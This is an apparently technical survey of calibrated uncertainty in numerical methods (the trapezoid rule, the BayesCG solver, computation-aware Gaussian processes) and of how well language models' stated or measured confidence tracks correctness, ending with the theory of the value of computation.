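The estimate is excellent, but the error bar is far too wide because eˣ is much smoother than a Brownian path. Under the prior, with σ = 0.565 and h = 0.1, the function typically strays from the straight line by about 0.09 in the middle of a gap. The exponential never strays by more than about 0.003. For a smooth function, the error of the trapezoid rule shrinks in proportion to h², while the stated deviation shrinks only as h^1.5. One factor of h in the stated deviation comes from the formula, and the extra √h comes from the falling estimate of σ. Over a large collection of smooth functions, nearly every true value would therefore lie close to the centre of its error bar.

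The same method can also give error bars that are far too small. The function sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven points of the ten-gap grid (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1). The program therefore fits σ = 0 and reports that the integral is exactly 0 with no uncertainty, when the true value is ½.

Hennig and colleagues compared two priors on exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), a smooth bumpy function. With a prior over jagged functions, which leads to the trapezoid rule, the stated error again shrank too slowly. With a prior over very smooth functions, the estimate converged much faster and the stated error shrank about as fast as the real error. They then drew a jagged function at random from the first prior and repeated the comparison. This time the trapezoid rule's error bars were well calibrated, and the smooth prior's were much too narrow.

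As they put it, one classical method corresponds to a family of priors, which all give the same estimate but different error bars. A century of evidence that the trapezoid rule gives good estimates therefore doesn't support any particular error bar around them. A program can choose the prior that best explains the values it has calculated, but this takes extra computation and works only if those values show how rough the function is, which the eleven zeros did not.

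### Solving many equations at once

Much of scientific computing reduces to solving a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a known table of coefficients, b is a known list of numbers and x is the list of unknowns. Solving n equations exactly takes a number of operations proportional to n³, which is too many when n is large. Iterative methods instead start from a guess and improve it. The best known is the conjugate gradient method (CG), which applies when A is symmetric and positive definite, as covariance tables are. Each step moves the guess in a new direction, chosen using how far the current guess is from satisfying the equations. A few hundred steps are often enough for many thousands of unknowns.

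Before a program finishes solving such a system, it can add up the equations with a chosen set of weights and get the exact value of one linear combination of the unknowns in x. Suppose there are two unknowns, with independent normal priors of mean 0 and variance 1, and the program has computed only that they add up to 3. The posterior mean of each is then 1.5, and each variance falls from 1 to ½. The difference between the unknowns is as uncertain as before.

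BayesCG, which Cockayne and three colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this to CG's search directions. With one particular prior, whose covariance is the inverse of A, its estimates are identical to CG's, so it seems to add error bars to a method people already trust.

To check such error bars, repeatedly draw a true solution X at random from the prior, compute b = AX, and run the solver for m steps to get an estimate xₘ and a covariance table Σₘ. The solver is strongly calibrated if

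Σₘ^(−1/2) (X − xₘ)

has a standard normal distribution for every m. In words, errors measured in units of the stated spread behave like standard normal noise. Reid, Ipsen and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Properties of the Probabilistic Numeric Linear Solver BayesCG*, describe an equivalent game. A judge receives the posterior and two vectors, one the true solution and the other a random draw from the posterior. If the solver is calibrated, the judge can't tell which is which.

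Reid and colleagues ran three versions of the solver on random problems with 1,806 equations. The table compares the average squared error (in a measure weighted by A) with the squared error that the posterior implied.

| Version | After 10 steps: actual / stated | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesCG, inverse prior | 51.8 / 1,800 | 0.574 / 1,710 | 0.0000036 / 1,610 |
| Random directions | 1,780 / 1,800 | 1,690 / 1,710 | 1,510 / 1,510 |
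| BayesCG, prior built from 50 extra steps | 57.2 / 53.9 | 0.517 / 0.467 | 0.0000034 / 0.0000033 |

After 300 steps, BayesCG with the inverse prior had practically solved the equations, but its posterior still implied an error almost as large as at the start. In exact arithmetic, the posterior's error figure starts at 1,806 and falls by one per step, whatever the solver finds, because each step settles one of 1,806 directions. This is correct if the directions are chosen without information about the solution, and the version with random directions is indeed calibrated. But CG computes its directions from b, which is A times the solution, so they already reflect the solution and lead the solver to where much of the error lies. The Bayesian update uses what the solver finds along each direction but ignores the information used to choose that direction. In *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian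 Processes*, Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2025) explain that BayesCG is miscalibrated because the numbers it collects are quadratic in the unknown solution, and it processes them with a formula that is valid only for linear ones.

The version with random directions is calibrated but nearly useless, because five-sixths of its original squared error remains after 300 steps. It resembles the forecaster who gives every candidate a 30% chance of being prime.

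The last row of the table shows a repair by Reid and colleagues, who build the prior from the progress of CG itself. To judge the error after 100 steps, they run 50 more and use the fall in squared error over those 50 as their estimate of the squared error at step 100. This estimate is slightly too low because it leaves out the error that remains at step 150, but it is accurate when the solver converges quickly. However, by the time the error bar for step 100 is ready, the program has a better answer from step 150, which has no error bar. The posterior also has the wrong shape, though it is roughly the right size. In a stricter test that takes account of the direction of the errors, its results did not overlap at all with those expected of a calibrated solver.

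Cockayne and colleagues gave up Bayes' rule and instead draw many starting guesses from an initial distribution, run an ordinary solver from each, and use the spread of the results as the error bar. If a solver halves the distance to the answer at every step, then after three steps the error is an eighth of what it was, and so is the distance between any two runs. A true solution that was a plausible draw from the starting distribution is therefore still a plausible draw from the results. Cockayne and colleagues proved that this gives strong calibration for a class of simple solvers that apply the same linear formula at every step. The result holds even for a solver that moves away from the answer, because its error bars grow along with its errors.

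CG does not belong to that class, so they tested it for a weaker property. Suppose we draw a solution from the prior, run the solver, and draw one sample from the posterior. If those samples follow the prior over many repetitions, the solver is weakly calibrated. This applies the rule that today's probability should equal the expected value of the later probability to whole distributions. On a system of 440 equations, with 100 draws and ten steps per run, BayesCG failed the test for all three priors they tried. CG passed all three times when started from random guesses, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.68.

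Passing the weak test is only modest evidence that a solver is reliable. For example, a solver could always return the true solution with its sign reversed and give no error bar. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the solver's outputs follow the prior exactly, so it is weakly calibrated even though every answer is wrong.

### Missing data and missing computation in one error bar

Wenger and colleagues separated uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty due to limited computation for Gaussian processes fitted to noisy measurements. The formulas are the ones above, with the noise variance added to the diagonal of K. With n measurements, most of the computation goes into solving a linear system with n unknowns, and the usual approximations treat an unfinished solution as exact.

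Wenger and colleagues instead attach a distribution to the solution of that linear system and carry it through to the final prediction. After i steps, the solver has built up a table Cᵢ that approximates K⁻¹. The variance of the prediction at x is then the sum of two terms:

from limited data: k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

from limited computation: k(x, X) (K⁻¹ − Cᵢ) k(X, x).

Calculating either term requires K⁻¹, which takes too much computation. But K⁻¹ cancels when the two terms are added, and the total is k(x, x) − k(x, X) Cᵢ k(X, x). So the program can get the whole error bar with little computation, without calculating how much of it comes from each source.

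For example, suppose the temperature in a village has prior variance 1. Two nearby weather stations give readings that also have variance 1, each with correlation 0.6 to the village temperature and 0.2 to the other reading. Using both readings would reduce the variance of the village temperature to 0.40. If the program has processed only one, the variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Of this, 0.40 is due to limited data, and reducing it would require a third station. The other 0.24 is due to limited computation, and the program can remove it by processing the second reading, which it already has.

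In this version, each step processes one measurement, and unfinished computation has the same effect as measurements not yet made. Other versions process a weighted combination of all the measurements at each step. In every version, the computational part of the uncertainty is small where there are no data, because there was nothing to compute.

Wenger and colleagues also proved a worst-case guarantee. For a true function h and the estimate μᵢ after i steps,

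|h(x) − μᵢ(x)| ≤ ‖h‖ × √(total variance at x + noise variance),

at any point x that is not one of the measured ones. The norm ‖h‖ is a single number that is larger for functions that fit the kernel less well. The bound is tight, in that some function comes arbitrarily close to it. Nobody knows the norm of an unknown function, though, so the guarantee fixes the shape of the error bars and leaves their scale open. A worst-case bound can also be very loose for a particular function. The analogous bound for the trapezoid rule uses the Brownian-motion kernel, for which the norm is the square root of the integral of the squared slope. For eˣ that is 1.79. With ten gaps the bound on the error is 1.79 × 0.1/√12, or 0.052, and the actual error is 0.0014.

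Each step of the method takes a number of operations proportional to n². For 50,000 measurements, that is on the order of 2.5 billion operations per step, compared with 125 trillion for the exact solution. Wenger and colleagues tested the method on standard datasets with 5,287 to 57,247 training points. The version based on CG made the same predictions as a widely used CG implementation and scored almost identically on a measure that rewards well-sized error bars. It needed half the computation because its error bars reuse work already done for the predictions. They also compared another version with a popular approximation that summarises the data by a small number of representative points. Given the same representative points, their method made better predictions and had better error bars on every dataset. However, the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation, since the popular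 method's computation grows only in proportion to n.

### Calibrated versions

The CG version's error bars are much too wide, which a worst-case bound allows. The cause is the same as in BayesCG, because the solver's steps depend on the measured values. Hegde and colleagues proved that if the solver is calibrated and its estimate depends linearly on the measurements, the final predictions are calibrated too.

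They therefore replaced CG with the Gauss–Seidel method, which goes through the equations in order and solves each for one unknown while holding the others fixed. It uses the same linear formula on every pass, so the argument about errors and spreads shrinking together applies to it. They tested it 1,000 times on functions drawn at random from the prior, with 400 measurements and only five passes. If a method is calibrated, the true value should fall equally often in each tenth of the stated distribution. The Gauss–Seidel results were consistent with this (p = 0.67), but the CG results were not (p = 0.008). With CG, the true values bunched in the middle, which happens when error bars are too wide.

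Gauss–Seidel also predicted more accurately than CG for the first few steps, which Hegde and colleagues had not expected, but CG overtook it later. The pattern was the same on three public datasets. Hegde and colleagues argue that calibration matters most in the first few steps, because after many steps the uncertainty from unfinished computation is small compared with the uncertainty from limited data. The drawback of the Gauss–Seidel version is that it has to start again for each new set of prediction points, whereas CG does its work once and can then predict anywhere.

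All these guarantees assume that the true function is a draw from the prior and that nobody tuned the prior to the same data. Real problems break both assumptions. Hegde and colleagues tried one real problem, air temperature over the whole globe at midnight on 1 January 2024. They used 64,700 training points, 100 held-out points and a prior fitted to a coarser grid. The Gauss–Seidel version again passed the calibration test (p = 0.47), and the CG version remained miscalibrated. This is encouraging, but it covers only one temperature map.

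### Correct coverage as the data grow

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives statisticians reason to hope that a wrong prior won't matter once they have enough data. In ordinary models with a fixed number of unknowns, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution whose width doesn't depend on the prior and matches the real size of the errors. The theorem is much harder to extend to unknown functions, which have infinitely many degrees of freedom.

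In September 2026 Gaudlitz and Wang (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises Theorems for Bayesian Probabilistic Numerics*, proved such theorems for partial differential equations, which relate an unknown function to its own rates of change and describe things like heat and fluid flow. Write the equation as L[u] = f, where u is the unknown solution and L is a known combination of derivatives. Their data are noisy values of the right-hand side at N random points:

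Yᵢ = L[u₀](Xᵢ) + σεᵢ,

where u₀ is the true solution, each εᵢ is independent standard normal noise and σ is now the size of the noise. The prior is a random sum of basis functions, and it includes finer details as N grows.

They prove that the posterior, centred on its mean and scaled up by √N, approaches a fixed normal distribution. Under a further condition, which limits the error from leaving out fine details, the difference between that mean and the true solution, scaled the same way, approaches the same distribution. The posterior's spread therefore matches the real errors in the limit, so a 95% interval for, say, the average of the solution over a region should contain the true average in about 95% of repetitions. The results also hold with the posterior centred on its most probable function, which is usually much easier to compute than the mean.

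The strength of the convergence that the theorem guarantees depends on the order of the equation. For second-order equations, such as the one for steady heat flow, it guarantees that the mean squared error approaches zero in up to three dimensions, but it guarantees this for the largest error at any point only in one dimension. The theorem also requires the true solution to be sufficiently smooth.

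More evaluations made the calibration worse in the trapezoid example, but they repair it here because the evaluations are noisy. In Gaudlitz and Wang's limit, the errors come mainly from averaging noise of a known size. An integration program has exact values, so its error depends entirely on how the function behaves at points the program hasn't evaluated, and only the prior provides information about that. The theorems therefore apply to a mixture of missing evidence and missing computation, and don't cover the purely computational case. Like the theorems about logical induction, they describe a limit and give no guarantee for 250 points, the number in Gaudlitz and Wang's illustration.

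### What other computations would need

These methods need a prior over solutions and a known relation between partial work and the result. In the prime number example, the density of primes gave the prior, and the limit on how often a composite number passes a Miller–Rabin test gave the relation. Half a page of a language model's reasoning has no such known relation to the answer. To apply Bayes' rule, one would need the probability that the model would write that half page if the answer were 42 and the probability if it were 41, and nobody knows how to calculate either.

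The method of checking does carry over. It needs only a set of problems that are practical to solve completely, so that the uncertainty stated partway through can be compared with the final result. The flaw in BayesCG also carries over, because it can arise in any process that chooses its next step based on what it has found. BayesCG's error bars were too wide because they ignored how well CG chooses its steps. A program that tries one method after another until something confirms its first guess, and then counts only the confirmation, also ignores how its steps were chosen, but it ends up overconfident.

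Running a little longer to see how much the answer changes is harder to apply to language models. It works for CG because a theorem guarantees that every step reduces the error, so a small change over 50 steps usually means little error is left. A language model's answer may stop changing only because later steps build on an early error, just as the eleven zeros were consistent with one another but gave the wrong integral.

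## What a language model's confidence measures and where it is too high

Researchers can't yet apply Bayes' rule to a chain of thought, so they measure a language model's confidence in other ways, which often give different numbers for the same answer.

One measure of a language model's confidence is the probability of the answer's tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Longer answers get lower products, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.88 here.

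A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. The model can write a percentage, or it can answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether its answer is right. In the second case, the confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Researchers measure agreement by asking the model the same question several times and calculating the share of answers that match the most common one.

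A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes the model's hidden states (the numbers its layers compute) as input. Researchers record these states on many questions, mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict the mark.

Only the probe is trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Token probability measures how predictable the answer's wording is, and agreement measures how repeatable the answer is, so either can be high for a wrong answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared a probe with token probability over several turns of conversation. On questions where the models' answers stayed wrong, changes in the two measures were weakly related, with rank correlations between −0.09 and 0.27.

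### What a chain of thought does to each measure

Write x for the question, r for a chain of thought and a for an answer. The probability that the model ends up at a is an average over all the chains it might write:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r).

Agreement among samples estimates the left-hand side. The token probability at the end of one chain is only P(a | x, r), where r is that chain. Suppose 60% of a model's chains conclude that the answer is 42 and 40% conclude that it is 41. Once a chain contains the words "so the total is 41", the model is almost certain to write 41. The token probability is therefore close to 100% after either kind of chain, while agreement on 42 over many samples is about 60%.

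Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They measured it in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their main score, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how quickly the error rate falls as the least confident answers are discarded. It is 0 if this works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if the model is less confident in every wrong answer than in any right one. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL when it answers directly and when it is prompted to think step by step.

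| Questions | Accuracy | Token probability | Yes/no self-report | Agreement among 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79% → 76% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| General knowledge | 56% → 52% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Expert-level exams | 38% → 46% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| Visual mathematics | 64% → 70% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

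Token probability became a worse guide on all four datasets, including the two where reasoning raised accuracy. Agreement became a better guide on every dataset except pet breeds, a pure recognition task where reasoning didn't improve accuracy either. In a version of the model trained to reason, the gap on visual mathematics was wider, with token probability scoring 0.01 and agreement scoring 0.77.

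To test their explanation, Welch and colleagues blanked out every mention of the predicted answer in the chain of thought, kept the final answer fixed and recomputed its probability. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's 0.50 without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The test was less clear on mathematics, where blanking random tokens did a lot of damage, perhaps by breaking the calculation.

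The rejection ratio measures only discrimination, so a high score doesn't mean that an answer with 70% agreement has a 70% chance of being right. Measuring agreement also requires ten chains of thought instead of one, and like a majority vote, it can't reveal a mistake that all the chains share.

### Forecasts before and after an attempt

A confidence figure also depends on whether it is given before or after the model attempts the problem. Beforehand, it forecasts whether an attempt will succeed, and the best forecast is the model's pass rate on that problem, if it is known. Afterwards, it estimates whether a particular answer is right. If the pass rate is 60%, the ideal forecast beforehand is 60%, but a perfect reviewer would later give 100% to the correct answers and 0% to the rest. A reviewer who has seen both the problem and the answer has more information, so the later estimates should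 distinguish right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the earlier forecasts.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models in advance how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them try. They switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

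In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues attached money to the forecasts. Each model could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, earning $1 for each accepted task it solved and losing $1 for each it failed. The tasks were chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The models saw how their accepted contracts turned out, but even on the ninth contract every model's average forecast was above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did learn to earn more, mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. All the models chose roughly rationally given the probabilities they stated, so their decisions reflected their forecasts, and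 the poor decisions came from errors in those forecasts.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made before and after an agent attempted 100 harder programming tasks, each requiring changes to several files. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, with either a neutral prompt or instructions to look for bugs.

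| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after (neutral) | AUROC before | AUROC after (neutral) | AUROC after (bug hunt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, the forecasts made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the neutral reviews did, but no single difference is statistically significant. For example, the 95% intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex are 0.50–0.75 for the forecasts and 0.46–0.70 for the reviews. The safer conclusion, still a surprising one, is that seeing the finished patch brought no measurable benefit.

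Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task, the agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on an exact setting name that the agent could not look up. The reviewing agent found the patch's logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

The bug-hunting prompt lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It lowered the GPT model's forecasts for good and bad patches by almost the same amount (11 and 12 percentage points), so it improved calibration but not discrimination. An ordinary statistical correction of the neutral reviews gave a calibration error of only 0.01. But the correction can't help anyone choose which patches to check, just as relabelling the overconfident forecaster's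 90% as 60% didn't help in the prime number example. For the other two models, the forecasts fell further on bad patches than on good ones, which would be an improvement in discrimination, but 100 tasks are too few to confirm it.

Consulting several models did not solve the problem either. Before the attempts, the three models agreed on success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

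Models are also overconfident outside programming. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 agents on online shopping, household tasks described in text, and simulated copies of real websites. The agents' confidence exceeded their success rate on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true figure only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

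Researchers can correct such intervals using past errors. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30% of the questions, divided each error by the width of the stated interval, and found the value that about 95% of these ratios fell below. If that value is 3, an interval from 50 to 60 around an estimate of 55 becomes 25 to 85. This method, called conformal prediction, brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. It works only if the new questions resemble the ones used for the correction, and it often leaves intervals too wide to be very useful.

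### Does longer reasoning make a model overconfident?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that reasoning improves calibration. It compares six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, all of about 32 billion parameters. Each model gave answers and confidence levels on six sets of questions, and the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The gain didn't depend on higher accuracy. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 answered fewer correctly than the ordinary version (57% against 64%) but had a lower calibration error (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

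Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models after each tenth of the chain of thought and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration generally improved as the chain went on in the reasoning models, but not in the ordinary ones. They then edited one model's chains to find out which parts mattered. On a trivia benchmark, its calibration error was 0.04 with the full chain and 0.15 with no chain. Removing the passage in which the model discussed its own confidence raised the error only to 0.06. Removing the detours, where the model tried an alternative or went back on a step, raised it to 0.16, which was no better than having no chain.

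Without hedging words such as "maybe", the calibration error rose to 0.11, but the AUROC also rose, from 0.78 to 0.84. The model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. These levels were too high overall, but they separated right answers from wrong ones well.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well models match the confidence that experts assign to statements about climate science. Larger thinking budgets made the models more overconfident. This is compatible with the result from Yoon and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with ordinary ones rather than the same models at different budgets. Reasoning models also topped the climate benchmark, and when Yoon and colleagues lengthened the reasoning chains by appending "Wait", they found no reliable improvement in calibration.

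The subject probably matters too. Experts' confidence in a climate statement depends on the state of the evidence, and a model that hasn't learned this can't work it out by thinking longer, just as it can't work out an obscure person's birthday.

A later paper, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026), concludes that some reasoning can make calibration worse, but its evidence is much weaker. Hiremath and Hiremath gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with four prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning. The reported calibration error was 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with a little, 0.050 with a medium amount and 0.015 with a lot. Only 42% of responses across the study were usable, and the model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is unsure.

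These figures can't be right. Calibration error counts the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of forecasts as positive, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel:

Σ wₘ |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ| ≥ |average confidence − average accuracy|,

where wₘ is the share of forecasts in group m. With no reasoning, Hiremath and Hiremath report an overall gap of 0.49, more than ten times their calibration error. If the gaps themselves are correct, they show overconfidence falling by half, to 0.245 with the most reasoning, while accuracy rose from 46% to 74%.

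Hobor and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of nine models and found no consistent effect on accuracy or on how often the models' intervals contained the truth. More effort only widened the intervals relative to the estimates. Welch and colleagues' results show that the effect of reasoning can also depend on how confidence is measured, since the same chain of thought can make token probability less informative and agreement more informative.

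Extra computation can also improve calibration while leaving the answers almost unchanged. In *JevCascade*, Li and Chen (2026) studied models that choose from a list of options in a single pass and write no text. They ran each model several times with the options in a different order and averaged the probabilities. Two passes cut the calibration error from 0.09 to 0.03, but even sixteen raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on average. Averaging removes the effect of the order but adds no new reasoning, so the model's top choice rarely changes. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, their smallest model scored 46.0% with 32 passes, while a model five times its size scored 72.4% with one. None of these models reasons step by step, so the result doesn't settle the dispute about chains of thought.

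Current evidence suggests that reasoning that tries alternatives makes the confidence mid-sized models state more accurate, at least on trivia and exam questions. Longer reasoning does not reliably improve it further, and may raise confidence without making answers more accurate when the model lacks the evidence it needs.

### Confidence that drifts in a predictable direction

The rule that today's probability should equal the expected later one gives a test of language models that needs no answer key.

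Kaddour and colleagues' agents gave clearly miscalibrated forecasts. The researchers collected forecasts before and after each task, and also partway through, by showing a second agent the work so far. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average forecast was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Estimates from the neutral reviews of the finished patches then averaged 61%. The agents succeeded on 27% of the tasks, so calibrated forecasts would have averaged 27% at every stage. The fall in confidence during a run also did little to predict whether it would succeed, because confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell slightly more in the successful ones.

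Barkan and colleagues found a drift in the other direction when they had ten models work through 499 programming tasks and asked for a forecast after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others. Here the working agent made the forecasts, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to inspect the work. The tasks and models also differed, so it is unclear why the drifts were opposite.

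He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested for a subtler pattern, in which a model's view moves further in the direction it already leans. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.) They fitted the line

later belief − earlier belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief.

If beliefs follow the rule, the slope β₁ is zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones. He et al. tested six models with three different prompts on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. With ordinary chains of thought, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. The three exceptions were all paper decisions, under a prompt that told the model to stick to its first view.

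The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. With a slope of 0.103, the difference in confidence between a claim that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% grows by about 6 percentage points in one step of reasoning.

GPT-4o estimated these probabilities by reading the reasoning and scoring the belief expressed at each step; the models didn't state them. Its scores correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about twenty problems. Random scoring errors can't explain the positive slopes, because if GPT-4o scores the first belief too high, the next score will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope down. But a systematic error could explain them. If a model has settled on a view from the start and writes more assertively towards the end, GPT-4o would record a growing belief even though the model's view hadn't changed.

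A positive slope also doesn't show which probabilities are wrong. If claims given 70% reliably move to 80%, and 80% of them are true, the first probability was too low and the final one is correct. On forecasting questions, the set-ups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores, which suggests that reasoning made the beliefs too extreme. He et al. did not systematically study models trained to reason, but they included one, DeepSeek R1, and its slope was positive in all nine of its chain-of-thought tests.

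### What probes read from hidden states

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) lists earlier results in which probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 when they read a model's intermediate answers, and 0.79 after only its first step of reasoning. Few of the listed studies checked whether the probe was merely detecting which questions were hard. Some systems already use confidence signals to stop reasoning early.

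A probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting only whether a question is easy or hard, even if it detects nothing about how a particular attempt is going. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a pass rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 10%. The probe gives every easy question the same high score and every hard one the same low score. Since 90% of right answers come from easy questions and 90% of wrong answers come from hard ones, a random right answer outscores a random wrong one 81% of the time and ties with it 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.90.

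*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes of a model's hidden states with visible features on a task in which models write conclusions from given premises. Before the model answered, four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than every probe when carried over to new test conditions. After it answered, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, also predicted correctness better than the probes. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROCs were 0.95 for the visible features and 0.82 for the hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a reader can recognize without a probe.

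The probes' performance also depended on how the answers were marked. Keyword matching marked 15.7% of the answers correct, and the probes did about as well as the visible features. When two language models marked the answers carefully, they counted 5.5% as correct, and the probes did worse than the visible features. Keyword matching depends partly on an answer's wording, so a probe that detects the wording can predict the mark without detecting whether the answer is right.

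A better control compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same layers four times. The probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Across questions, its AUROC was 0.76, against 0.52 for token probability. On 1,164 further questions, token probability combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. But in 73 pairs of answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, so it detected something about the attempt itself.

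Much of that information was also in the text. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens predicted success about as well as the probe. The same-question test was inconclusive on school mathematics problems and on a second version of the model.

Kirin's earlier experiments show how easily a check on an answer can be mistaken for a forecast. The probe read everything up to the line marked "FINAL ANSWER", but an audit later found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion above that line.

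Run length can mislead in the same way. Matsnev tried to predict which agent runs would fail by multiplying the confidences the agent stated at each step. On the household tasks, this gave AUROCs of 0.90–0.96. Replacing the stated confidences with random numbers gave 0.92–0.94, because long runs usually failed and multiplying more numbers below one gives a smaller product. The number of steps alone gave 0.96–0.99.

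A probe's score can also rise while the model's answer stays wrong. "Not One Belief" tracked a probe's score on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, through conversations in which the model kept answering incorrectly. The score rose by about 0.32 on questions that were not in the probe's training data. Evidence from other models was mixed. On three of them, the scores of a large share of probes trained on shuffled labels rose as much.

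In Kirin's experiments, the probe helped decide which finished answers to keep. Keeping only the 70% it scored highest raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. But once the model had answered the same question several times, the early probe added nothing measurable beyond the agreement among those answers.

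## The value of one more computation

A system that gives its answer a 30% chance of being right may or may not have good reason to keep working. That depends on what is at stake, what further work could reveal, and what the work costs. The value of a computation combines these in one number, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost. For a computation c with possible results r, it is

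Σᵣ P(r) × maxₐ U(a | r) − maxₐ U(a) − cost of c.

U(a) is the expected utility of action a, meaning how good its outcomes would be on average, given the reasoner's present probabilities. The middle term is the expected utility of acting now on the option that looks best. U(a | r) is the expected utility of action a once the reasoner has seen result r. Because the reasoner doesn't know in advance which result will come, the first term takes the expected utility of the best action after each result and averages it over the results. The cost includes computing time, money and any harm from the delay.

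A computation that can't change the decision has no benefit. If the same action is best whatever the result, the first term is the average of that action's later expected utilities. That average equals the action's current expected utility if the reasoner's current probabilities equal the average of its possible later ones, so the first two terms cancel and only the cost remains.

Savage asked in 1967 how a theory of rational choice could allow for the cost of thinking. I. J. Good had already distinguished "Type I" rationality, which follows decision theory whatever the reasoning costs, from "Type II" rationality, which takes that cost into account. In 1968 Good proposed choosing which chess moves to analyse by the expected benefit of the analysis. Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, independently applied the idea to decisions in general by setting out the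 main decision, comparing several ways of analysing it further and picking the most economic. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined the "expected value of computation" much as above. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar theory for game-playing programs. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning to select computations* that Russell and Wefald, unlike the others, credit a computation with everything the reasoner gains by continuing in the best way afterwards, minus the cost of that computation and all the later steps.

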